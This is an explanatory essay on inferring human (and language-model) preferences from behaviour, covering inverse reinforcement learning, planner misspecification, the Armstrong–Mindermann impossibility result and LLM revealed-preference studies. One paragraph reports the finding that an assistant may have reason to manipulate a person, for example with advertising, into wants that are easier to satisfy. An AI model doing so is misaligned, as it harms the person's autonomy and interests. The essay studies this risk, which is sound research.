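Most records of people's choices don't include the goal. In a 2017 blog post, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her real goal could score 100 per cent, but only if its other details are also right. If it wrongly predicted that she would take every Sunday off, it would be wrong on about 14 days and score worse than the model with the wrong preference.

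The difference matters when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the better-scoring model predicts that she will keep doing the boring task.

The available data make this mistake more likely. Companies have far more snapshots of many people than long histories of individuals. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question different voters each time. If Hillary Clinton's support rises by 2 per cent after a speech, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, a snapshot of a thousand students on one evening can't show whether the ones studying enjoy it or have their exam later than the ones resting.

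Facebook and Google have long histories of individual users, but mainly of their online activity. A log might show a student reading Wikipedia and course notes for months, but leave out the exam she passed and the internship she got as a result. The reading then looks like a hobby, because the log includes the work she put into her plan but not the reward.

A model that includes a person's goal may not score better than one that mistakes her plan for a taste. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that it would, since people working towards a goal behave differently from people enjoying themselves. A student with an exam coming, for example, skips the chapters that aren't on the syllabus, and a model that included her goal would predict this. But they point to a case where similar reasoning failed. Linguistic theory says that sentences have a tree structure, so researchers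 expected models that used trees to predict words better than models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence. The tree models did worse. Trees helped mainly in unusual sentences, which had little effect on the average score.

This example is dated, because language models trained largely to predict the next word now write long, grammatical texts. Good prediction can therefore bring structure with it, which makes the objection stronger than it was in 2017, at least for an algorithm with enough data. But nobody designed a part of these models to hold the tree, and an algorithm that predicted students equally well could contain information about their goals without any part of it being a usable reward function. Someone would still have to find the goals and separate them from the habits.

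A person's false beliefs can also mislead an algorithm, as they would mislead someone watching Sam eat wasabi. Steinhardt and Evans note that if a person travels to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she likes walks.

### People who put things off

The people in the examples so far carry out their plans. Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone who cares about a task, such as writing a paper, but keeps putting it off. She has nine days to do it. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit on the day she does it, finishing brings a later reward R, and each day of delay reduces the reward very slightly. The simulated writer does the work on the ninth day, whereas a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never, because if it is worth doing, waiting makes it worth less.

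Hyperbolic discounting, a relative of the quasi-hyperbolic model that economists use, explains how she could do this and still care. It gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after she works. Ignoring the tiny penalty for lateness, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore waits, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the last day she can't put the work off any longer, so she works, because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not working.

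Steinhardt and Evans had two algorithms estimate R from her behaviour, day by day. One assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it mistook her delay for indifference and assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it took. When she finished the paper on day nine, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started, so it learned almost nothing from seeing her finish. The other algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

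The second algorithm came from an earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which models people who discount hyperbolically and may also have false beliefs. It distinguishes naive planners, who expect to weigh the options later as they do now, from sophisticated planners, who correctly predict that they will weigh them differently.

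In the main example, Alice and Beth are looking for somewhere to eat. Both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. The shortest way to the café passes a branch of the donut shop, and another branch is slightly nearer to where they start. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route and ends up in the donut shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids it.

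With k again at 1, suppose a donut is worth 4, the café is worth 10, and each step takes one unit of time.

| Option | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Donut shop on the way | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 10/9 = 1.11 |

Alice picks the short route. But at the door of the donut shop, she values a donut at 4 and the café, two steps further on, at only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would actually get her a donut worth 0.80, so she compares the nearer donut shop with the long route and takes the long route.

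An algorithm that assumes rational planning can't explain Alice's choice. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, her failure to reach the café is evidence that she likes it more than donuts, but not so much more that she could have walked past the donuts. With the numbers above, the café must be worth between 7 and 12.

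Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned from two earlier trips that the walker liked the café, then rated explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest, ahead of a wish for variety or a long walk. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background. Many suggested a false belief, for example that Alice "did not know there was a closer location", or a preference for one branch over the other. Both explanations were more common than temptation. The algorithm picked out the same three leading explanations.

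The third experiment asked 50 people to infer a walker's preference from three trips, two to the donut shop and one to the café. Counting visits favours donuts, but 54 per cent of participants thought that the walker preferred the café, and the algorithm gave that preference a probability of 59 per cent. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. This is decent evidence that people don't simply count choices, but much weaker evidence that they recognise when a choice was due to temptation. The experiments also don't show that the inferences are correct, because the walkers were imaginary and the only standard was what other people thought, which Evans and colleagues say should be replaced with a better one.

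### Two reward functions in one person

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Alexander Peysakhovich, 2018) models temptation another way, by giving one person two reward functions. The impulsive function assigns 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while the reflective function assigns them −1 and 1. The person follows the reflective function but, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, incurs a penalty for resisting temptation, which is ψ for each unit of impulsive reward she gives up. The donut is then worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so she takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

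If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both functions discount the snack, but the impulsive one discounts it more. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive function and 0.99 for the reflective one, she orders the kale smoothie for any ψ up to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders the smoothie for tomorrow. Peysakhovich extends the model to long sequences of actions.

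Peysakhovich placed a simulated person on a grid with a donut and a smoothie. When she started near the donut, she ate it, and when she started further away, she walked around it to reach the smoothie. He then ran inverse reinforcement learning on her routes and supplied the true discount factors. The version that assumed a single rational planner inferred that she likes donuts, because that model has no other explanation for why she eats one whenever she starts nearby. A designer who relied on this result would offer her a donut rather than nothing, which is a loss under the reflective function.

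When the algorithm assumed the correct two-function model, it recovered both functions well. Peysakhovich also tested algorithms that assumed the wrong version of this model. In one version, the calculation of self-control costs takes account of her later restraint, and in the other it does not. An algorithm that wrongly assumed the first version still got her preferences in the right order, but one that wrongly assumed the second did as badly as the rational model. All these results depend on counting the reflective function as what she really wants, which Peysakhovich stipulates and could not have inferred from the data.

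### How small does the error have to be?

A nearly correct model of the planner can thus succeed or fail. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general which errors an algorithm can tolerate, even with unlimited data. They use two standards for whether an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. The weaker standard requires the two functions to have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

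An algorithm that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error under either standard. Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Alice at the door of the donut shop doesn't qualify, because her usual choice there is not the best one. Under the stricter standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of c. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead.

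These results require an exact match. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had previously supposed. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one in any environment where actions make a difference. This holds for every planning model that uses an ordinary discount factor and depends only on how rewards affect the comparison of actions, which includes all the usual ones.

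The student shows why. Here are two reward functions she could have:

| | Studying tonight | Exam tomorrow | Action value at 0.9 | Action value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −1 | 10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Extreme | −901 | 1,010 | 8 | −2.1 |

The extreme function adds 1,000 to tomorrow's reward and takes 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 from tonight's. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel out, so a student with either function behaves the same way. At 0.89, the 1,000 added tomorrow is worth only 890 tonight, and the shortfall of 10 outweighs everything else. An assistant that inferred the extreme function and then planned for her with a factor of 0.89 would advise her to rest. Researchers call this kind of shift between present and future rewards potential shaping. The taste for studying in the original example comes from shifting 10 units the other way, from tomorrow to tonight.

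Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead. Suppose someone walks on ice, and whenever she steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives her 1 for each of these moves. Another gives her −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On ice she behaves the same way with either, but on firm ground the first makes her want to step right and the second makes her want to avoid it.

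A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who barely prefers studying and someone who barely prefers resting both choose almost at random, so their records are nearly identical even though their preferences are opposite. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't solve the problem, because large numbers in a reward function can cancel out and leave only a tiny difference between the options.

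The theorems describe the worst case, and few students find an evening's study 901 times as bad as the mild function implies. In the earlier table, where the observer knew that the exam was worth 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changed the inferred pleasure of studying by only 0.1. Knowing one reward from some other source rules out the extreme function. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true function has to be among those that remain. The theorems show that inferred rewards can be wrong even when the fit is good and the planner is almost correct, but not that they usually are.

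Later work has mostly supported this. In a doctoral thesis that brings the theorems together, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Skalse concludes that nobody will realistically remove all error from models of human behaviour outside very narrow domains. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), research from 2023 found that when actions vary continuously, even arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

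The theorems on discount factors left hyperbolic discounting open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that it raises a different problem even when the observer has the right model. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefit is 30, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for successive steps. Before joining, the plan to exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the new member goes home. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and not join, just like someone with no interest in getting fit. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically doesn't contain enough information about their reward function to identify the best policy. Adding hyperbolic discounting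 to the model, as Evans and colleagues did, can therefore correct a mistaken inference, but the observer may still be unable to tell which inference is right.

### Learning the planner, or changing the circumstances

*Supervised Reward Inference* offers one way to avoid assuming how people plan. The method trains on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and so learns how the two are related, even when people pursue those rewards badly. This requires knowing the rewards in the training examples. Researchers can arrange that by setting people a task and paying for results, but it is much harder to find out why someone spends her evenings with a textbook.

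Another approach is to make the assumed planner more flexible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the number of steps that a person looks ahead vary with the situation, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for highway driving. The paper proves that changing the discount factor cannot reproduce the effect of a limited horizon. Someone who looks three steps ahead gives the fourth step a weight of zero, while any discount factor above zero, such as 0.5, gives it a positive weight. But the proof covers only these weights. If the observer may also change the reward function, a short-sighted person with different rewards can again make the same choices as someone who plans further ahead. The paper sensibly presents its inferred rewards as descriptions of each participant within one environment, and does not claim that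 they are the true rewards or that they apply in other environments.

The exam example suggests watching the same person in different circumstances. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can work for an algorithm that learns from an expert's behaviour in several environments. The expert may be slightly mistaken about the goal, or more or less erratic than the algorithm assumes. If one reward function close to the true one explains her behaviour in every environment, the learned reward function will work about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from the usual error from limited data.

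This guarantee limits the pessimistic theorems, but its condition excludes the mistake we started with. If the observer assumes that the first student is short-sighted, no single level of liking for studying explains both why she studies before an exam and why she rests when there isn't one. But the observer can now see that the model doesn't fit, which was impossible while there was always an exam.

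Observing someone's choices in different circumstances can help an algorithm tell a plan from a taste, but may not be enough to tell a taste from a compulsion. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in many situations, but Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes.

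## Can an algorithm separate preferences from mistakes by watching behaviour?

Bob may smoke because he likes it or because he keeps making the same mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer who watched Bob in every possible situation still couldn't tell which without assuming something about how he makes decisions.

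They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the rewards into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose Nora takes chocolate every time the trolley comes round. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for fruit | Nora's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She gets what she wants |
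| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She always gets what she wants least |
| Indifferent: takes chocolate whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |

The indifferent planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function, so no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function.

The anti-rational planner is also more general than the example suggests. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

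(−p)(−R) = p(R).

If p is forgetful and a little lazy, −p is equally forgetful and lazy in pursuing the opposite goal. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a counterpart in which she wants the opposite of everything, but her mistakes lead her to behave the same way.

The far-sighted student's twin gets a reward of 1 from studying and −10 from the exam, and always picks the action with the lowest value. She studies before the exam and rests when there isn't one, just as the original student does. Cancelling the exam therefore can't distinguish the two, although it did distinguish the student from her short-sighted double.

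An assistant that acts on the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable reward. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest. Scientists solve many similar problems with this principle, called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

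Given a program for a pair, we need only a few more symbols to apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three absurd pairs are hardly longer than that, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. For the indifferent planner, we write down the policy and add a reward of zero. For the rational one, we reuse the trick that makes a utility function fit any choices, giving a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. For the anti-rational one, we negate that reward and have the planner minimise it.

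A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. For the students whose bids for a keyboard rose with their social security numbers, the pair would have to specify how many dollars of each bid came from the number, and the bids don't contain this information. People also disagree about what information to add. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 what the rational response to the Allais paradox was, they got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

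This part of the case is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, since nobody can list every short program. The argument from the twin doesn't depend on that conjecture. A sensible pair and its twin differ by two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what Nora wants from its opposite.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but expect any reasonable language to express a minus sign or a search for the highest number briefly. Someone would have to know which pair is sensible before choosing a language to favour it.

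Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. We could penalise programs that run slowly, but a small shortcut makes the absurd pairs run almost as fast as the policy. We could require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, which excludes all three absurd pairs. But a pair that is indifferent in half of all states and rational in the other half might still pass.

### Alice at the poker table

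Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a hand of Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, so on the cards alone she is almost certain to win, but he has been betting very confidently.

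Alice calls, matching Bob's bet so that they both show their cards. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, having concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each, combined with a different belief about Bob's cards, leads her to call.

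Watching Alice in other situations can show whether she wants Bob or money only if we already assume a great deal about people. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that we could normally settle the matter by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she catches sight of his cards. But to interpret this behaviour, we assume, for example, that Alice confides in her friends honestly and that, once she has seen Bob's cards, she will do whatever gets her what she wants. Without such assumptions, Alice could want Bob and yet behave in every situation like someone who wants money. She would be a very strange person, but no observation of her behaviour could rule out this possibility.

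The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt ordinary judgements about ordinary people. We are confident that Alice wants the money because of what we know about human beings, and an algorithm lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it or the algorithm can learn it. Armstrong is fairly optimistic that an algorithm can learn it, because people make such similar assumptions about each other. They mostly agree on when someone is angry, for instance, and that drink impairs judgement. He describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

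### Knowing everything that someone would do

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a related point in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an algorithm with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

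More data can't help, because the table already contains all of it. Making the model more accurate, the usual goal in machine learning, can't help either, because a perfectly accurate model of Nora would also reproduce her lapses. To do better than she does, an assistant needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Without one, it can't determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard.

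In narrow tasks such as driving, a crude error model is good enough. Christiano doubts such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, where nobody can easily say what a person who made no mistakes would do. He also warns against inferring people's preferences from what evolution shaped the brain to achieve, since that is probably reproductive success.

To separate preferences from mistakes, an algorithm needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people are likely to value, or about what counts as a mistake, that can't be learned from observation. A weak normative assumption is that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out the anti-rational twin and the indifferent planner, but Bob's smoking could still be either a taste or a mistake, because someone who usually gets what they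 want can still have one bad habit.

The choice of assumption matters even more when an assistant can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes Nora buy a juicer. On one account, she is rational throughout and values juicers whenever she has seen the advertisement. On another, her values have not changed and the advertisement overrode her judgement. Both accounts predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an assistant that assigns the first account a very low probability may have reason to manipulate her, if the wants it can induce are much easier to satisfy than her current ones.

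### Watching someone in many environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that observers can learn far more if they choose the circumstances in which someone acts than if they watch that person in only one. Some of the ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each changes no decision. The remaining ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test every comparison, and better experiments can remove it.

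In their method, an observer finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying in it and a gamble between the best and worst. Suppose chocolate is the best snack and a stale cracker is the worst. The observer offers Nora either fruit for certain or a gamble between chocolate and the cracker, and raises the chance of chocolate until she switches to the gamble. If she switches at 70 per cent, the value of fruit to her is 70 per cent of the way from the cracker to chocolate.

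An experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can run many such comparisons at once. With 1,000 states, about 27 environments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1 per cent of the full range. In a more realistic test, the experimenter could only move the walls of a maze. One square was worth 10 and a few others were worth 1, and the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

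All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. If Nora treats a 70 per cent chance as if it were 50, she will switch at 70 per cent even though fruit is only halfway up the scale. The twin who wants the cracker most and always picks what she wants least also switches at 70 per cent. Testing more environments removes the ambiguity from untested comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the person chooses well.

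But mistakes can sometimes help an observer infer preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can infer her preference from this mistake if he knows she is an optimist.

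### Learning the biases from data

If observers don't know how someone errs, an algorithm might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but she might have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An algorithm that treats all mistakes as random noise can't distinguish between these explanations.

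Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn a person's biases from the data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added assumptions, including that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the algorithm was first given 7,000 tasks with known rewards, from which it could learn how the person plans. In the other, it was given no rewards. Its planner started out optimal and then adjusted to the data, on the assumption that people are close to rational.

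They tested both on simulated walkers in small mazes. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged risks. Each kind had a reliable and an erratic version, making twelve in all. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

| What the algorithm assumed | Average score |
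|---|---|
| The walker is optimal | 67% |
| The walker is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The walker is close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| The walker plans as in the tasks with known rewards | 90% |

Learning the biases thus worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But when Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point, the score fell to about 3 per cent, so most of the method's success depended on the assumption of near-rationality.

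The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For the perfect walker, exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planner only 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages are more favourable to the learned planner than this conclusion suggests, because the exact method scored only 72 per cent across all twelve walkers and failed almost completely with some of the erratic ones. But the walkers were simulated, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

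### Asking, and looking inside

Asking people what they want, instead of inferring it from mazes, also requires an assumption about mistakes. In the comments on his post *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah considers a proposal to ask people how they want their lives to go and then work out their values from the lives they choose. He points out that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except for what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this assumption is better than most but could still be wrong. The person who made the proposal replied that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

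Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An observer who relies on their answers must decide which order gives the right ones.

An algorithm could also look at how a decision is made. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants the money, even if both always make the same move. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns only behaviour.

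It also assumes that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, but the variables in a brain aren't labelled. A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up adds that when someone imagines what a friend wants, her brain contains a model of the friend's wants, and an observer who found that model would have to know that the wants weren't hers.

### Language models as test subjects

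Some of these ideas are easier to test on language models than on people. Researchers can give a model the same choice hundreds of times without it remembering the earlier times, and ask separately what it believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical decisions. They tested GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning, and two other models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

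If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed case
- defer: a fixed cost.

Suppose a model never defers and diagnoses the disease whenever p is above 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected costs of a missed case and a false alarm are equal, so the model must treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm. Without the probabilities, we couldn't tell a model that assigns a high cost to missed cases from one that overestimates the risk of disease. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs by assuming that the models were Boltzmann-rational, then checked how often the models' decisions were the best ones given those costs and the stated probabilities. They also asked the models to state their costs directly.

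| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | The same, when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The stated costs predicted the models' behaviour poorly, which counts against simply asking them. The inferred costs fit much better, but part of that fit was easy to achieve. In several tasks the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring explains that regardless of what else they might care about.

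In the last column, each model was told the probability it had given in another conversation. This adds no new evidence about the patient, so a consistent decision-maker should choose as before. Instead, the models deferred less, and the inferred costs changed substantially. Perhaps the models had not been using those probabilities when they first decided, or perhaps a number in the prompt changes how they weigh the outcomes. Either way, the costs inferred from the original choices don't describe preferences that stay fixed while beliefs vary.

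Yamin and colleagues found the same when they gave models accurate probabilities. They predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its beliefs changed but its costs did not. The actual improvements were, if anything, slightly smaller where they had predicted larger ones, with a correlation of −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they also let the costs change, but they had to estimate the new costs from the same decisions they were explaining.

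Inferred costs were more useful for predicting how models would respond when told to adopt particular costs. Models whose inferred costs were further from the target tended to improve more, as predicted, with a correlation of 0.56. But models often undershot or overshot the target, and sometimes moved away from it.

### Fitting wants and errors together

Yamin and colleagues model error as a single noise term. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a much richer model of error. The subjects were three language models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each played with a partner that followed a fixed rule, which the prompt disclosed. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round both players chose a number from 0 to 10. In one game, the players contributed tokens to a public good; in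 another, they contributed to avert a possible collective loss; and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

Apart from a constant scale, the value of an outcome to the model is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weight m is for money, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The weight e is for the environment, and q is for inequality, which the model may dislike or, if q is negative, like. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1.

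Five further parameters describe how the model falls short of maximising U. It may discount later rounds, and on a fraction ω of its decisions it may consider only the current round. It may pick the best action unreliably, tend to repeat its last action, or lapse, with probability ε, and choose at random. The probability of an action is then

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full planning) + ω × P(one round)] + ε/11,

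where the two P terms follow the Boltzmann rule with a bonus for repetition.

Wants and planning have to be fitted together, because different combinations of them can produce the same choices. Suppose each token contributed to the public good costs the contributor a net 0.4 tokens and gives the other player 0.8, and that the partner copies whatever the model did in the previous round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute, because giving up 0.4 now brings back 0.8 in the next round. An altruistic model that never looks ahead will contribute too. An observer who ignored planning would mistake the selfish model's contributions for generosity. The final round can separate the two models, because the selfish planner then has nothing to gain and stops contributing.

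Abels and colleagues first had the models play the games without telling them what to value, and gave them 15 choice tasks as questionnaires, ten established and five newly designed. In the questionnaires, all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight, and mostly gave less weight to the environment too. Failures of planning can't fully explain this difference, because the models also earned more for themselves in final rounds than the questionnaires predicted.

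The researchers then described 24 preference profiles to the models in words. Some profiles put all the weight on money, inequality or the environment, and others divided it equally between two or three of these. The profiles also differed in whether inequality was good or bad and whose earnings mattered, and one gave no weight to anything. Across the other 23, the inferred weights matched the intended ones well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the questionnaires. Individual results could still be far off. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about averting a loss, but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource.

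Within each game, the fitted model predicted new choices better than a version that kept the intended preferences and fitted only the errors. This is decent evidence that the departures from the instructions were systematic. Parameters from one game also predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as an optimal planner with the intended preferences. That is a weaker test, because the optimal planner makes almost no allowance for error. Abels and colleagues transferred the error parameters along with the preferences, so the accuracy can't be attributed to the preferences alone.

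### Does better prediction make the inferred preferences real?

Shah and colleagues' experiment is a warning against assuming so. They also measured how well each method predicted a walker's moves after they had rearranged the walls. For the perfect walker, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Value of the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no assumption of near-rationality | 72% | 3% |
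| Learned planner that starts out optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |

The method that best predicted the walker's moves inferred almost worthless rewards, and the one that inferred the best rewards was the worst at prediction. Several moves are often equally good in these mazes, which lowers the accuracy of even a good method. Still, the best predictor clearly contained a lot of information about what the walker would do. Its learned planner could use the numbers in its reward function, but a perfect planner that pursued the same numbers collected almost no reward.

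The language models' inferred preferences also have twins. If we reverse the sign of every weight in U and have the planner seek the lowest value instead of the highest, every choice keeps the same probability, so no test of prediction, in these games or any others, could favour the original. Abels and colleagues exclude the twin by requiring that better actions are never less likely than worse ones and that money and the environment never have negative weight. They also start by assuming that the models probably plan ahead and choose reliably, so when a want and an error explain a choice equally well, they attribute it to the want. These assumptions are sensible, but they don't come from the data, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

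Prediction across games favours a set of weights over cruder accounts of Qwen's behaviour, such as a list of its moves in one game, which can't predict its moves in another. If the weights also stay the same when the rules, wording and available information change, it is more reasonable to treat them as a lasting feature of the model. Yamin and colleagues' costs failed a test of this kind, and the environmental weights in the games only partly passed it.

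How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. If the goal is to predict how Qwen will play a fourth game, they only need to forecast well. But correcting Qwen's mistakes requires knowing which of its choices are mistakes, and two accounts that forecast equally well can give opposite answers.

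## Do people who rate AI answers judge the present or the future?

A developer can ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train an AI system on these ratings, instead of inferring goals from behaviour. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into usable assistants. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and coding, but advice and explanations are harder to check, so developers still rely on ratings for them. A rating is also a choice, and the developer has to make an assumption about what it means. The rater may simply like the answer, or may expect it to lead to something good.

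### From comparisons to a reward

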